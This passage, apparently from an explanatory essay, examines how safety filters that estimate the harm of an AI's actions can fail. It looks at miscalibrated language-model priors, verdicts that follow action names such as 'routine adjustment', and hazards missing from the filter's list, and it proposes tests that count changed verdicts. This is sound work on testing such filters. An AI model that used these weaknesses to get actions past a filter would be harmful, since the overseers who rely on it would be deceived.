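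Asking more models may not help much. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, paraphrased questions and the two companies' models, and an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one. A designer who treated those 20 answers as independent would place too much confidence in a wrong estimate. Much of the shared error arose because the models reported each feature's effect by itself rather than with the other features held constant. Similarly, a model might attribute bursts to wide valve openings when old pipes caused them, because the plants with wide openings also had old pipes.

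The models' stated uncertainty was unreliable too. The safest method in the study mixed the elicited prior with an uninformative one and let the data shift the balance between them. Its error was at most 7.5 per cent above that of the best method tested on every outside problem. A filter could use such a mixture, but for S and H the balance would stay where the designers set it.

### When the question changes

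Zou and Liu also tested whether the models responded to column names or to descriptions. They replaced the column names in the New York data with neutral labels and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 rearrangements, the answers followed the descriptions. But when they kept meaningful names and shuffled only the descriptions, the prior hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems. A filter that relied on names in this way might give a low estimate to anything called "routine adjustment", whatever its description said.

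Other tests check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked a model separately whether each of three labels applied, when exactly one of them did. The three probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 on 159 of 160 items. For a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, the average sum was 0.71. An excess of 0.14 over three questions is nearly 0.05 per question, about as large as the filter's entire harm threshold, although errors may be smaller for very improbable events.

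Training can reduce or increase this inconsistency. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) regrouped the answer options for models that make decisions about images. On a measure of inconsistency where 0 is perfect, the smallest model scored 9.3 on its most confident answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 13.4, and a method that trains for coherence lowered it to 1.9.

The probabilities a language model gives also depend on how it is asked. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning shifted the probability ratings of every model tested, but in different directions for different models. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model's written answer could rate two outcomes as equally likely while its next-word probabilities favoured the one listed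 first. Designers who take a prior from a language model therefore also have to decide whether to use its written answers or its next-word probabilities.

None of these experiments involved estimates of harm, so the errors may not carry over unchanged. The results are still a reason to test any filter whose theories are sentences, including LawZero's.

### The prior inside a network

A neural network has a prior even if nobody specifies one. Many settings of its weights fit the training data equally well, and training ends at one of them. Whatever makes training more likely to produce some functions than others works like a prior.

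Researchers can observe it by setting a network's weights at random and seeing which function the network computes. Sterkenburg discusses one such experiment with small networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0s and 1s. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, which the experimenters measured by how far a standard compression program could shorten the function's table of outputs. The result hardly depended on how they drew the random weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, as developers commonly do in training, is already a strong prior for short programs.

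Sterkenburg argues that finding a measure of description length that fits these networks does not show that they approximate Solomonoff's prior or any other privileged standard, because every predictor corresponds to some such measure. The compression program is itself a description language that somebody chose, so the results don't show a simplicity prior arising without a choice of language, although they appear to.

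The valve example shows what such a measure might favour. We can list sixteen openings, the first twelve inside the tested range, and write 0 if the pipe holds and 1 if it bursts. S gives sixteen 0s, and H gives twelve 0s followed by four 1s. A code that records each run of identical digits with 5 bits (one for the digit and four for the run's length) needs 5 bits for S and 10 for H. S then has 32 times the weight of H, and the α rule at 0.05 permits the opening. If the designers instead gave the network a single input indicating whether the pressure exceeds the pipe's strength, H could be almost as simple as S. The choice of inputs therefore has some of the same effect on simplicity as the choice of vocabulary in a written language.

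We don't know whether this kind of simplicity suits hazards. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the older theory of learning had a proof connecting the simplicity of a class of models to good predictions, but no such proof exists for the simplicity of individual networks. It also reports an argument that the bias of the most common networks suits images but not tables of data. Pressure readings and alarm logs are tables, so this bias may not suit them. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) questions whether what is simple for a network is also simple in logical terms. A sudden failure at a threshold is easy to describe in a sentence, but it could be a function that training rarely finds.

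Designers could measure this by training many networks from different random starting points on data from the tested range and counting how many predict a burst beyond it. If one network in 65 learned H, as the weights in language A would suggest, they would have to train about 190 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. The count would also show only what training tends to produce, not how likely the pipe is to burst.

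### Counting changed verdicts

Designers can get a usable prior for a filter from interviews, language models or trained networks, but each source can give a different prior when someone changes the description. A tipping point shows how large a change would reverse the filter's verdict. Designers also need to know how often ordinary changes reverse it, which they can measure by running the same filter many times on the same action. The procedure proposed here varies three things between runs.

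| What varies | Example versions for the valve |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Will the pipe burst?"; "Will the pipe hold?"; "How many of 1,000 such pipes would burst?"; a neutral name for the action |
| List of hazards | the designers' list; a second team's list; one hazard split into four; one hazard removed |
| Source of the prior | description lengths in two languages; engineers with performance weights; a language model |

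Combining four versions of each gives 64 runs per action, or 12,800 for a test set of 200 actions. The designers choose one combination as the reference and count how many of the other 63 verdicts differ from the reference verdict, counting new blocks and new permissions separately. They also repeat the reference run several times, because a language model's answer to the same question may vary between runs.

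The table compares the rules on a small version of this test. It uses the three languages, with H either whole or split into sixteen variants.

| Rule | A, whole | A, split | B, whole | B, split | C, whole | C, split | Changes from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | permit | permit | block | block | permit | permit | 2 of 5 |
| Maximising rule | block | permit | block | block | permit | permit | 3 of 5 |
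| α rule, α = 0.05 | permit | permit | block | permit | permit | permit | 1 of 5 |
| β rule, β = 0.95 | permit | permit | block | block | permit | permit | 2 of 5 |

The α rule changes its verdict least often, but only because it misses the split hazard in language B. A stable verdict doesn't show that a rule blocks hazards, since a filter that permitted everything would never change its verdict.

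The test set therefore has to include actions whose outcomes are available to the designers but not to the filter, such as accidents and uneventful operations from other plants' records. A good filter blocks the dangerous actions in nearly all 64 runs and permits most of the harmless ones. Following Zou and Liu, designers can also attach the description of a dangerous action to the name of a harmless one. Here the verdict should change, and if it doesn't, it depends only on the name.

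Errors can be nearly the same across paraphrases and across companies, so 64 matching verdicts may be little better evidence than one. The number of different actions tested is a better guide than the number of runs. If the verdict stays the same across these versions for all of 200 actions drawn at random from the filter's ordinary work, the designers can be 95 per cent confident that the versions would change fewer than about 1.5 per cent of verdicts on such work. They learn much less about actions unlike any of those tested.

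Removing a hazard from the list is the most informative variation, because it repeats the fault-tree experiment on the filter. The designers take an accident caused by corrosion, delete every mention of corrosion from the list, and check whether the weight reserved for unlisted causes still leads the filter to block the action. If the filter does no better than the mechanics did, what it permits depends on whether the people who wrote the list thought of the right hazard.
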